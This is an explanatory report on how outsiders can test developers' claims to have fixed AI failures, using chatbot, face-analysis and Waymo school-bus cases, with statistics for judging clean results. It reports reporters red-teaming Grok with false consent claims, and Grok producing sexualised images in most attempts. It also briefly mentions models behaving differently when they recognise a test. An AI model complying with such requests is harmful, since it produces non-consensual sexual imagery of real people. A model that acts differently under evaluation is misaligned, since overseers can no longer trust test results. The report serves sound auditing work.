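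Safeguards can also weaken. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, point out that fine-tuning can remove them even when the new training data contain nothing harmful. They also found that trivial changes to the setup had surprisingly large effects on safety test results. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning could make a model less safe or safer, depending on the test, and that longer training generally helped. An update does not necessarily undo earlier fixes, but a test run before it is weak evidence about the updated model.

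### When a narrow fix is the right one

Narrow fixes are fast, and speed can matter most when the harm is serious. If a chatbot calls an innocent man a child murderer, blocking his name immediately is better than leaving the accusation in place while engineers look for the cause, even though the block inconveniences other people with his name. But this justification weakens with time, and the block on Hood's name was still there in December 2024, about a year and a half after Ars Technica first noticed it.

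Narrow fixes are also easier to validate. Google can try every phrase on a list, but not every possible question about liver tests. And sometimes the problem itself is narrow. If Pico has the wrong term dates for one school, correcting those dates may be enough. Kutasov and colleagues think training directly on the problem is sensible for something like one specific jailbreak.

Targeted training can help with larger problems too. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agent failures, discusses InjecAgent, a test of how easily prompt injections mislead an agent. Models with safety training were substantially less vulnerable than agents of similar ability that relied on prompts alone. The training did not eliminate the problem, but a third party is still better off if a harm becomes much rarer.

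### Telling a first patch from a false claim of repair

A filter can be a responsible first step, but announcing it is misleading if the developer claims it fixes more than it does. The most useful evidence is test results on cases that the developer did not use to make the fix. If the reported behaviour has nearly stopped but related cases fail as often as before, the fix is narrow.

| Question for the developer | Answer that suits a sensible first patch | Warning sign |
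|---|---|---|
| What did you change? | "We have blocked this answer while we look for the cause" | "We have fixed the problem", with no description of the change |
| What did you test? | The reported case and differently worded ones, with separate results | Only the reported case, or one combined score |
| Where does the change apply? | A list of products, versions and languages | The consumer app only, described as the whole service |
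| What else changed? | Results for harmless requests, including people with the same name | No check for refusals or new errors |
| What happens next? | A date for reviewing the patch, and a repeat of the tests after each update | The developer has closed the case |

A new failure after the patch doesn't by itself mean the developer's claim was false. OpenAI had promised Hood a filter, and ChatGPT's refusal to discuss him was consistent with that promise, though clumsy. OpenAI's reply about Holmen is harder to assess. It truthfully said it had updated its models, but didn't identify which change had stopped the accusation or say whether it had tested for other false claims about him.

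## Testing a claimed fix from outside

Anyone who can use a chatbot can repeat the reported question and see whether the answer has changed. Checking whether the fix covers anything else takes longer, but needs little more than an account, a spreadsheet and a few evenings. Robotaxis are harder to test because outsiders can only watch them.

### The procedure

1. **Pin down the claim.** Ask the developer what it changed, in which products and countries, and from what date. If it won't say, test each product separately and don't merge the results.
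2. **Reproduce the original case.** Ask the exact question by the original route, in a new conversation, because earlier messages can affect the answer. It is best to do this before the fix arrives as well. A tester who never saw the behaviour can't show that it has stopped.
3. **Vary one feature at a time.** Change the wording, the language, the product or the person concerned, and leave everything else alone. If two features change at once and the behaviour returns, the tester won't know which one mattered.
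4. **Add held-out tests.** These are questions the developer has not seen, so it cannot have fitted the fix to them. Someone who hasn't read the complaint should write some of them, since the reporter will tend to think of cases like the reported one.
5. **Add controls.** These are harmless requests that should still work, such as the school's term dates, so that a blanket refusal doesn't pass.
6. **Repeat each test,** since answers vary. Decide beforehand what counts as a failure, and record every attempt, including error messages. (How many repeats are enough is a question for the next section.)
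7. **Retest after updates,** with the old questions and some new ones.

### A test grid for the school in Leeds

Suppose the developer of Pico, the invented assistant that called a school's kitchen nut-free, writes that every version of the app has referred allergy questions about the school to the school since 20 November. The staff tested Pico from new accounts on 17 November, and they repeat the tests on 23 November. A parent who doesn't know which answers came from which date marks them all. The results here are also invented.

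| Test | What changes | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are the lunches safe for a child with a nut allergy?" | Nothing (original case) | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| The same question about milk | Allergen | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| "Can Ola eat the brownies? She carries an EpiPen." | Wording | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| The original question in Polish | Language | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| The original question on the website | Product | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
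| The original question after a chat about the menu | Earlier messages | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Held-out questions, each asked once | Everything | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Control: "When does the spring term start?" | – | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Control: "How much does a school lunch cost?" | – | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Excluding the controls, failures fell from 33 of 50 to 13 of 50. The developer could truthfully claim a 60% improvement, but the separate rows are more useful. Pico now handles questions that mention an allergy in English, but does no better with questions in Polish or questions that only imply an allergy. It has also stopped giving the price of lunch, so the fix probably affects lunch questions in general. With only five tries per row, a change from three failures to two would not be evidence of improvement.

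Once the staff have put a question to Pico, the developer can find it in its own records. The school therefore wrote 40 questions, drew 20 by lot for the first round and held out the other 20 for the second. Drawing lots makes it likely that the two sets are about equally hard.

The school can now reply that the fix works for the reported question but not for two of the variations, and that it has broken something harmless.

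### Systems that outsiders can't question

Testers who want to know how a robotaxi responds to school buses have to wait for it to encounter one, because nobody can ask it what it would do. They also have to record the encounters it handles correctly as carefully as the ones it doesn't.

Fixed cameras record every pass the same way, but Austin's stop-arm cameras miss robotaxis that stop and wait for the bus. If the buses also keep continuous footage, staff could watch a random sample of stops and count both the robotaxis that passed and those that waited.

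Logs can fill some of the gaps. Suppose a school district's buses record when and where drivers switch on the red lights. The district could send the robotaxi company that list and ask which stops its cars encountered. To check the reply, the district could hold back footage of 20 encounters it already knows about and count how many the company lists. If the company lists 19, its reply is probably close to complete. If it lists only 11, the reply is missing too many encounters to give a reliable violation rate.

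Using volunteers is the cheapest option, but their observations are the easiest to bias. An organiser should choose the stops and times at random in advance, or volunteers will gather where they expect trouble. For every robotaxi that meets a bus with flashing lights, the volunteer records the time, the number plate, the direction of travel and whether the car waited until the lights went off. Volunteers should also record mornings when no robotaxi appears, so that these aren't counted as good driving. Occasionally, two volunteers should record the same stop separately to see how often they disagree. Volunteers should stay on the pavement and not stage any encounters, especially with children.

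Testers can still look at one feature at a time by sorting the records afterwards, for example by make of bus or direction of approach. A staged session, like the one Waymo and the district held in a parking lot, allows much better control. But the company knows about the session in advance, so the session can't serve as a held-out test.

### Face analysis after a public audit

The classic example of retesting commercial AI concerns software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's audit, Gender Shades, tested products from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++, on 1,270 photographs of parliamentarians from three African and three Nordic countries. All three products were least accurate for darker-skinned women. The auditors sent the companies the results in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names,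 in February 2018.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 with the same photographs. They added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. The gap in the table is the difference between a product's error rates for the groups it served worst and best.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
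|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

All three named companies had released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about six months. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men.

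Naming companies may have made them improve. IBM and Microsoft mentioned the audit when they announced their updates, which supports this. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody had tested those two companies in 2017. They may have been improving just as fast from a worse start.

IBM's own figures show why testers have to ask how a developer calculates its error rate. The company ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while the outside retest found 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with more than 99% confidence.

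The photographs were a partly held-out test. The auditors had not given them to any company, but the published paper contained enough information to rebuild the set, and Raji and Buolamwini later accepted that a company could have fitted its product to it. In *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?*, Qiu, Albiero and colleagues (2021) tested Amazon and Microsoft on the original set and on a large collection of police-style portraits. By then Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women on the original photographs was 3.3%. In the portraits, it was 7.1% for African-American women and 0.5% for white men. Qiu and colleagues suspected that companies had, in effect, trained on the famous photographs. That would fit Amazon's results, but it fits Microsoft's less well, because Microsoft's error rates on the two sets were about the same (4.1% and 3.7%).

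*Two-Face* (Jaiswal, Duggirala and colleagues, 2021) retested Amazon's and Microsoft's software on a different set, 1,600 photographs of celebrities that auditors had used about a year earlier. Accuracy on gender had hardly changed, but accuracy on age had fallen by 17 percentage points for Amazon and 21 for Microsoft. Jaiswal and colleagues wondered whether fixing one task had damaged another, but they couldn't check without access to the software. When they made the photographs grainy, Microsoft's gap between groups on gender rose from 1 to 36 points, although the filter was so harsh that Amazon's software detected a face in only 20 of the 1,600 photographs.

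A further audit, *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024), used new photographs that included many people from the Global South. It could not test IBM, which had left the market in 2020. All five systems it did test were less accurate for women than for men from the same region. On one set, of cricketers from the Global North, the gap ranged from nearly 3 points for Microsoft to nearly 10 for Face++. The original problem had become much smaller on the original photographs, but it remained on others.

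### Grok after X announced its limits

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days and estimated that at least 41% of them sexualised women. On 14 January 2026, X announced new restrictions to stop this (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*).

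Nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women in the US and the UK, tested the claim for *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times*. They uploaded photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed and asked Grok to put the people in sexualised or humiliating poses. They falsely told Grok that the person was a colleague, a stranger or a friend's sister who had not agreed. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporter had warned that the person was vulnerable, and in 17 the reporter had said that the purpose was to degrade them. On 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts.

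The rate fell from 82% in the first round to 67% in the second. Reuters could not tell whether Grok had changed or the difference was due to chance. Chance is a reasonable explanation, since a gap that large would occur at least one time in ten if nothing had changed. The second round is the fairer test of the fix because xAI's lawyers later dated its safeguards to 20 January, after the first round but a week before the second.

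The test had other strengths. The reporters gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, and all three declined every time, which showed that refusing such requests was possible. The reporters also separated refusals from other failures. Of the 24 prompts that produced no sexualised image, only seven brought a reply calling the request inappropriate. In other cases Grok gave an error message or no answer, or produced pictures of somebody else. A prompt that brings an error message might work a minute later, so the error doesn't count as a refusal. But the published results include no harmless requests as controls, so they don't show whether the new limits also blocked ordinary photo editing.

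xAI did not address the detailed questions. Its reply, which it sent repeatedly, was "Legacy Media Lies".

X's announcement and the reporters' results can both be accurate, because they concern partly different things. X had blocked sexualised images in Grok's public posts, and Reuters agreed that the flood there had stopped. The chatbot itself was still producing them. Other testers found more gaps by changing one feature:

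- **The person.** A reporter from The Verge uploaded pictures of himself, and Grok removed his clothes on request. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* suggests that the fix may have covered only women.
- **The product.** The non-profit AI Forensics found that people could get round the restrictions by using Grok's own website or Grok Imagine, its image generator, according to Euronews (2026).

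Common Sense Media's January review of Grok, *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), tested the mobile app, the website and the account on X. Testing each access point is a sensible minimum for any chatbot that has several.

### A retest in court

On 4 February 2026 Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that works against online sexual abuse, formally demanded that xAI and X withdraw Grok's undressing function. The companies replied on 9 March, categorically rejecting any suggestion that Grok could still make such images. The same day, Offlimits uploaded one photograph of a real person and got a sexualised video. The Amsterdam court concluded that this raised "reasonable doubt" about whether the companies' measures were adequate (quoted in Jahangir, 2026, *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*).

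A single video shows almost nothing about how often a safeguard fails. It was enough here because the companies had made an absolute claim. They had also weakened that claim by arguing that nobody could give a 100% guarantee. Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) reports that they also argued that xAI should not be penalised for the actions of malicious users. The court held that xAI controls what Grok can do and so has to prevent the images.

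In the ruling of 26 March, the burden was on the companies to show that their measures worked. They lost because they failed to do so, Golunova (2026) explains in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*. The court banned Grok from undressing people who live in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, with a penalty of €100,000 a day up to €10 million, and ordered the companies to confirm in writing how they had complied. Offlimits reads the ban as worldwide in practice, because Grok doesn't check where the person in a picture lives.

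Sexualised images kept turning up. In April the campaign group NCOSE (2026) cited an NBC News investigation that had found dozens of AI-generated sexual images and videos. In June WIRED found sexualised deepfakes of famous women on Grok's platform, and xAI removed the ones WIRED had found, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Images that are still online may be old, however, so WIRED's finding is better evidence about xAI's moderation than about what Grok would still generate, which someone can only learn by prompting Grok.

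### How a clean result can mislead

**The developer may have trained on the test.** Any published question can end up in a filter or in training data. According to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non consensual nude images*, the Amsterdam judgment reproduces the Dutch prompt that Offlimits used, so xAI could block that prompt and little else. The best protection is to keep a stock of unused questions, take a fresh batch for each round and publish only the used ones. If Pico does much better on last month's questions than on new ones of the same difficulty, its developer has probably fitted the fix to the test.

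**The system may recognise a test.** Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect a laboratory emissions test and cut pollution only then. Researchers noticed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. A chatbot may also behave differently under test, even if nobody intended it to. A model trained on many artificial scenes may behave well when a prompt resembles one, as happened with Claude and the blackmail scenes. Sending fifty near-identical questions in ten minutes could also reveal the test, because a worried parent wouldn't do that.

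Testers should write as users do, including spelling mistakes, and spread their questions over several days and several ordinary accounts. They can also ask the same thing twice, once like an exam question and once like a hurried message, and compare the results.

Records of real conversations avoid the problem, but their results depend on what users asked for. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok on 19 January, and Euronews reports that an "overwhelming" majority contained nudity or sexual activity. This shows that Grok could still make such images five days after the announcement, but it doesn't give a failure rate.

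**Different people may get different versions.** Besides running A/B tests, developers can vary a product by country or subscription. X restricted image generation through Grok's public account to paying subscribers, and applied further limits in countries it did not name. A tester with one account in one city could miss these differences. It is better to ask the same questions from several accounts, of different ages and types and in different places, and report the results for each separately.

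**The model may change without notice.** A clean result from October may describe a model that the developer replaced in November. Repeating the whole grid every week would catch this, but researchers have developed ways to detect changes with less work.

### Detecting that the model has changed

One approach is to collect answers to the same prompts at two different times and ask whether a single model could plausibly have written both sets. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, found that a measure called maximum mean discrepancy does this well. In simplified form it is:

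difference = average similarity within the old answers + average similarity within the new answers − 2 × average similarity between old and new

Suppose similarity runs from 0 to 1, and two answers from the same set score 0.6 on average. If an old answer and a new one also average 0.6, the difference between the sets is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.6, or zero, and nothing seems to have changed. If they average only 0.45, the difference is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.45, or 0.3. To check whether chance could explain this, the tester shuffles all the answers into two random groups and recalculates the difference, repeating this many times. If random groups almost never differ by 0.3 or more, the model has probably changed.

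Gao and colleagues developed a test that compares a model's answers with those of the original model. With about ten answers per prompt, it detected a typical alteration about 77% of the time. They applied it to 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models through an API, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from the original models' answers. A company may, for instance, have compressed the model to save money.

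*You've Changed* (2025) uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions, such as the lengths of old and new answers. If 40% of the old answers and 75% of the new ones have fewer than 50 words, the gap at that length is 35 percentage points. If no other length has a larger gap, the test gives the probability of a gap at least that large if the model had not changed.

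Some APIs also reveal the probability that the model gave to each possible next word or piece of a word. Small changes to a model shift these probabilities even when the text stays the same, so one short request can provide a lot of information. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 services from ten providers for more than four months. The researchers compared each day's numbers with the previous day's and raised an alarm only when the difference was far outside its normal range. They found 37 suspected changes in 29 of the services. Two of the providers said they couldn't share details, so the changes remain unconfirmed.

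*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) aims to make such monitoring cheap for someone with only ordinary access. It also describes a tradeoff that applies to every alarm, which is that higher sensitivity catches more real changes but causes more false alarms. Higher sensitivity is usually better for a third party, because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary retest.

None of these methods shows whether a change was for the better. The developer's fix may set off the alarm, and so may new standing instructions unrelated to the complaint. The absence of an alarm doesn't prove that all is well either, because if Pico starts reading a different website, its answers about one school could go wrong while everything else stays the same. The methods also mostly suit APIs, whereas parents use an app. A school would do better to ask a few fixed questions every week and leave the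 statistics to others. *You've Changed* suggests that volunteers could run shared "observatories" that collect answers from many models, which would spare each complainant the work.

### Legal and account limits

Some tests are illegal, however good the reason for them. In Britain, a person can be prosecuted for creating a sexualised image of someone without their consent. The Reuters reporters used pictures of themselves and each other, and did not request nudity or explicit sex, which US law might have covered. A school that wants to know whether an image generator still undresses pupils must not test it with a pupil's photograph, or with any picture of a child. It can report the earlier case to the authorities and ask the developer or regulator for test results. A consenting adult could test the function on a picture of themselves if the law and the product's terms allow it, but this would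 not show how the system treats pictures of children.

Terms of service are the more common obstacle. The school's grid should rarely cause trouble, but automated questioning, false details about the account holder and attempts to defeat a filter are riskier. Grok's terms forbid such attempts. In the United States, auditors who go beyond a product's advertised use may also have to worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. Gender Shades reduced that risk by using the companies' APIs as a paying software developer would.

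A company can also close a tester's account, which would end a series of weekly checks and could mean losing the saved conversations. Testers should export their results after each session and have more than one person taking part. Opening new accounts to get round a ban may break the rules.

The EU's Digital Services Act also requires very large platforms to give certain data to researchers who work in the public interest and meet its conditions. However, AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* reports that X refused the group's June 2025 application in wording it had used to reject many other requests. A school or a bystander would probably not qualify, and would need to find a research group willing to apply.

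## How many clean observations show that a fix worked

A system that fails one time in five still passes five tries in a row about a third of the time. So the zeros in the Leeds school's grid, each from five tries, are weak evidence that Pico now answers those questions safely. The rarer the failure a tester wants to rule out, the more clean tries they need.

### The rule of three

Suppose Pico gives a dangerous answer to one question in 500, or 0.2%, and no answer affects the next. Each answer then has a 99.8% chance of being safe, and the chance of 1,500 safe answers in a row is 0.998 to the power of 1,500, or about 5%. A tester who gets 1,500 safe answers in a row can therefore be fairly confident that the rate of dangerous answers is below 0.2%, because a rate of 0.2% would produce at least one dangerous answer in about 95% of such tests.

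Statisticians call the shortcut for this the rule of three:

after n clean, independent trials, the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence

The 3 appears because the chance of n clean trials is close to e^(−n × rate), where e is about 2.718, and this falls to about 5% when n × rate reaches 3. The 95% describes how reliable the method is, not the chance that a particular fix worked.

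| Clean trials | The failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

(The shortcut is too rough for the first two rows, which come from the exact calculation.)

The school asked for 50 correct answers. An assistant that makes a dangerous mistake on average once in 50 questions would pass that test 36% of the time. Passing therefore doesn't show that Pico is safe, though the test can expose a fix that does very little.

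If one trial fails, the limit rises from 3 ÷ n to about 4.7 ÷ n, and if two fail, it rises to about 6.3 ÷ n. Someone who sees one failure can still show that the failure rate is below 0.2%, but needs about 2,400 trials instead of 1,500.

### Counting by the week

The Austin school district can't use the rule directly, because it doesn't know how many trials there were. It can count violations per week instead. If violations happen independently at a steady average rate, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of any particular count:

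chance of exactly k violations = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

Here m is the expected number of violations, and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. The chance of no violations is e^(−m).

Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) puts the old rate at 1.5 violations a week. This matches the footage, which shows 19 violations in the 12.6 calendar weeks between 19 August and 14 November. Austin ISD's *2025 - 2026 Calendar* has seven weekday holidays in that period, leaving 57 school days, so the average was one violation every three school days, or 1.7 per full school week. The district's 1.5 is the more cautious figure for judging a fix, because it predicts fewer violations and so makes a period without any weaker evidence that the fix worked.

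At 1.5 a week, two school weeks should bring three violations. The chance of none is e^(−3), or about 5%, so two clean weeks are reasonable evidence that something has improved. Showing a large improvement takes much longer:

| Claim | Rate to rule out | Clean school weeks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Some improvement | 1.5 a week | 2 |
| Violations cut by half | 0.75 a week | 4 |
| Cut by 90% | 0.15 a week | 20 |
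| Cut by 99% | 0.015 a week | 200 |

Austin has about 34 weeks of school a year, so the last row would take almost six years.

This test would also usually fail a fix that removed exactly 90% of the violations. Such a fix would still allow an average of three violations in 20 weeks, with only a 5% chance of none. A violation during the 20 weeks therefore doesn't prove that the improvement was smaller than 90%.

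### Austin after the November update

Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025. The 13 days from 18 to 30 November passed without a recorded violation, but only four were school days. At the old violation rate, four school days would pass without a violation about 30% of the time.

| Dates | School days | Recorded violations |
|---|---|---|
| 18–21 November | 4 | 0 |
| 24–28 November (fall break) | 0 | 0 |
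| 1–19 December | 15 | 4 |
| 22 December–5 January (winter break and a staff day) | 0 | 0 |
| 6–16 January | 9 | 2 |
| Total | 28 | 6 |

(The total doesn't depend on the exact date of the violation that FOX 7 Austin lists for Saturday 13 December.)

Twenty-eight school days make 5.6 weeks, so the old rate of 1.5 violations a week predicts 8.4. The cameras recorded six. If the update had done nothing, the Poisson probability of six or fewer violations would be 27%, so a count this low would be unremarkable.

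Wayne Sneed, the district's police chief, concluded from the first of these violations that Waymo's changes "did not resolve the issue" (Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*). One violation is enough to conclude that, but not that the update achieved nothing. Six violations are consistent with anything from a fall of about three quarters in the rate to a rise of about half. The district would have needed to see three or fewer to call the drop an improvement with the usual confidence. An update that halved the rate would have produced three or fewer only about 40% of the time, so the period was too short to detect a halving reliably.

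Waymo claimed "material improvement" in January. It may have had better evidence of its own, but Austin's count didn't support the claim until the end of February. In early March, assistant police chief Travis Pickford put the total at 25 tickets, which implies no new violations after 14 January. That makes six violations in 55 school days, against 16.5 expected at the old rate. A count that low would happen by chance about 0.3% of the time, or about 1% after allowing for uncertainty in the old rate, which comes from only 19 violations.

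However, all six came in the first 28 of those 55 days, which would happen about 2% of the time if the rate had been constant. Perhaps something Waymo changed in January helped more than the November update did. This is only a hint, because the 28-day cutoff was chosen after looking at the data.

### "No citations since March"

On 9 November 2026, Waymo said in a statement quoted by Bot Mutiny that it had "received no citations since March". The last violation on record in Austin was on 25 March, a date reported in Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

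From 26 March to the last day of classes on 28 May there were 43 school days. Austin ISD's *2026 - 2027 Calendar* has another 53 from 18 August to 6 November. Together they make 96 days, or 19.2 school weeks. (The same period has 32 calendar weeks, and counting all of them would credit Waymo for a summer when few school buses were running.)

At the old rate, Austin's buses should have recorded about 29 violations in that time. The chance of recording none would be less than one in a trillion. By the rule of three, the new rate is below 3 ÷ 19.2 weeks, or 0.16 a week, which is a fall of about 90%.

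So if the statement is complete, it is strong evidence that Waymo's cars now pass far fewer of Austin's buses. It is still consistent with about five violations in a school year. The district, which issues the citations, could check the claim against its own records. But since violations continued until March, the statement is poor evidence that the November update was enough.

### What can spoil the sum

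The calculations assume that Waymo's cars meet stopped buses about as often as before, but they may now meet them more often. Waymo's recalls covered 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 and, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), 3,871 in June. Rivers reports that the figure was 4,488 by November. These are national numbers, but Waymo was also expanding in Austin, where it served 140 square miles by January.

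Suppose Waymo's cars in Austin met 50% more stopped buses that winter than in the autumn. The old rate would then predict 12.6 violations by 16 January, not 8.4. If the rate had not changed, six or fewer would happen only about 3% of the time, so the six recorded would be evidence of improvement. If Waymo had instead halved its driving at school times, the old rate would predict 4.2, and six would look slightly worse than before.

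The best remedy is to count encounters. If Austin's cars met 300 stopped buses a week (an invented number), 1.5 violations a week would be a failure rate of 0.5%. To show that the rate had fallen below that, the district would need 3 ÷ 0.005, or 600, clean encounters, which would again take two weeks. Waymo says it has thousands of encounters with school buses a week nationally, so it could collect 1,500 in a week or less, while a single district would wait months.

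A count of citations can miss events. The first event that Waymo linked to the fault, on 22 September 2025, drew no citation. Reports can also outnumber events. In its December 2025 request, NHTSA told Waymo to count a complaint and a field report about the same incident separately.

If cameras miss the same share of violations before and after a fix, say one in five, the measured percentage change is still right. Coverage in Austin is unusually good because all 519 of its buses have cameras, according to School Transportation News. Elsewhere, a zero may mean that nobody is recording. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Los Angeles district had no documented violations, but some may have gone unrecorded. Austin's bus drivers had reported no violations before the district reviewed its footage, Pickford reports in FOX 7 Austin's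 *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

Failures that happen together are a bigger problem for anyone testing a chatbot. Suppose a tester runs 30 questions 50 times each and gets 1,500 safe answers. If Pico tends to answer the same question the same way, most of the repeats add little. A standard correction is:

effective trials = total trials ÷ [1 + (repeats per question − 1) × correlation]

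The correlation runs from 0, when repeats are independent, to 1, when they always agree. With a correlation of 0.5, the 1,500 trials give as much information as about 59 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 5% instead of 0.2%. Asking 1,500 different questions once each is much better. Drivers' actions can also be correlated. Five human-driven cars passed the same bus as the Waymo on East Oltorf Street, and some of those drivers may have been following the others.

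People also tend to complain after an unusually bad spell, and the next spell will usually look better even if nobody fixes anything. Five of Austin's 19 violations happened in the period of about seven school days between Waymo's letter of 5 November and 14 November. At that rate, there would be 20 violations in the next 28 school days, so the six that followed would look like a 70% reduction. The district avoided most of this problem by going back through its footage to the first day of school. But the full term still covers more than one software version, because the faulty release reached most cars only in mid-September.

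Choosing a quiet period afterwards is just as misleading. At a steady average of 1.5 violations a week, a school year has about a 90% chance of containing at least one run of two clean weeks. The two-week test works only if the start date is set in advance. If the count restarts after each violation, the district should ask for a much longer clean run, because an unrepaired fleet would eventually pass a two-week test by luck.

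### Why "most incidents came after the fix" is not a rate

NHTSA said in November 2026 that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the update. Calculating the incident rates before and after the update also requires the length of each period, and preferably the number of encounters.

Austin's school calendar is a rough proxy for the country's. It had 58 school days from 19 August to 17 November 2025, and 164 from then until NHTSA opened its query on 6 November 2026. If the violation rate per school day had stayed the same, about 74% of incidents would have come after the update, because 164 of the 222 school days did.

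| Share of incidents after the update | Change in the rate per school day |
|---|---|
| Just over 50% | Fell by about 65% |
| 74% | No change |
| 90% | About three times as high |

"A majority" fits every row. Fleet growth would make the first row look better for Waymo, because more cars were producing the later incidents.

The result also depends on when the count stops. If NHTSA's count ended on 16 January, it would cover only 28 school days after the update, and a majority of the incidents in that time would mean that the rate had at least doubled. NHTSA treats the total as confidential, so outsiders can't tell which calculation is right.

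### Choosing the standard

The number of clean observations needed also depends on what the fix is supposed to achieve. In Austin, the district wanted no violations, while Waymo talked about improvement and human drivers.

The argument for a standard of **no failures** is that the law requires drivers to stop every time, and a child may be hurt if one doesn't. It is also the easiest standard for an outsider to use, since one video can show a breach. But no number of clean weeks can prove that the failure rate is zero, and even an extremely safe fleet will eventually have a failure if it is large enough. With 5,000 encounters a week, a rate of one in 100,000 would still produce a violation about every 20 weeks.

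Collisions are too rare to use instead. Blad cites an estimate of 42 million illegal passes by American drivers a year, and FOX 7 Austin quotes NHTSA's figure of 36 children killed by other vehicles near school buses from 2014 to 2023. Together, these figures give very roughly one death per 12 million illegal passes. Waymo's point that none of its violations in Austin led to a collision is therefore almost no evidence about the risk.

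**Better than before** is the natural test of whether a fix did anything. It requires only the district's own records and a reasonable allowance for exposure, and a developer gets credit for partial progress. But a system can pass this test and still be unacceptable. Koopman points out that "material improvement" is easier to achieve when a system starts out ten times worse than it should be.

The argument for the **better than humans** standard is that a robotaxi often replaces a human driver. If human drivers pass stopped buses more often, children may be safer with the robotaxi even though it sometimes breaks the law, and banning it until it is perfect could do harm. Axios reported that Waymo believed its update had met this standard, but testing that belief would require the human failure rate per encounter. If that rate were 1%, Waymo's old software, at the hypothetical 0.5%, would have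 failed half as often as the average driver while still passing Austin's stopped buses 1.5 times a week. The human rate also changes. Austin's violations fell from between 10,000 and 12,000 a year to just over 7,000 after the district put cameras on its buses, so a robotaxi that beat the average driver before then might not beat today's.

Koopman proposes a stricter comparison, with a careful and competent human driver in the same situation. This seems the best standard for judging robotaxis around school buses. It excuses mistakes that even a careful driver would make, such as missing a stop arm hidden behind a lorry, but not mistakes that people make because they are distracted or drunk. A careful driver almost never passes a bus whose signals are plainly visible, so in practice the standard allows almost no failures unless there is a good explanation.

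There may be no useful human comparison for Pico, so the school has to decide how many dangerous answers it would accept. With 100,000 allergy questions a year, an error rate of 0.2% would mean 200 wrong answers. The developer would need to run about 30,000 trials without an error to show that the number is below ten a year.

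## Regulators' checks, interim restrictions and reopening a case

Waymo knows how many school buses its cars have encountered, which the Austin school district does not, and why each car moved off. NHTSA can compel the company to disclose both, and the agency's information request of 3 December 2025 is a useful checklist for anyone who doubts that a developer has fixed a problem.

### What NHTSA asked Waymo for

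NHTSA defined the behaviour by what a witness would see, not by its cause, and it counted every allegation Waymo knew of as an incident. Waymo therefore couldn't leave out a violation because it disputed the facts or blamed a remote assistant. These are the main items from the 12 requests:

| What NHTSA asked for | What it helps to establish | What an outsider could ask for in a letter |
|---|---|---|
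| How often each car had met a stopped school bus | The failure rate | A weekly total for one city |
| The exact software version in each incident | Whether the car already had the fix | The same, for incidents the outsider reported |
| Every complaint, citation and internal report, and how Waymo learned of each incident | How much the company's own monitoring misses | The total, and how many came from outside |
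| Video, including the remote assistant's part | Whether the car yielded first, and who decided that it should go | A chance to view the video of one's own incident |
| The car's planned path and its predictions about other road users | Why the car moved | A written explanation, since the data itself is probably out of reach |
| All tests and analyses, finished or planned, with the criteria used | What the company counts as a pass | The number of test runs, the results and the pass mark |
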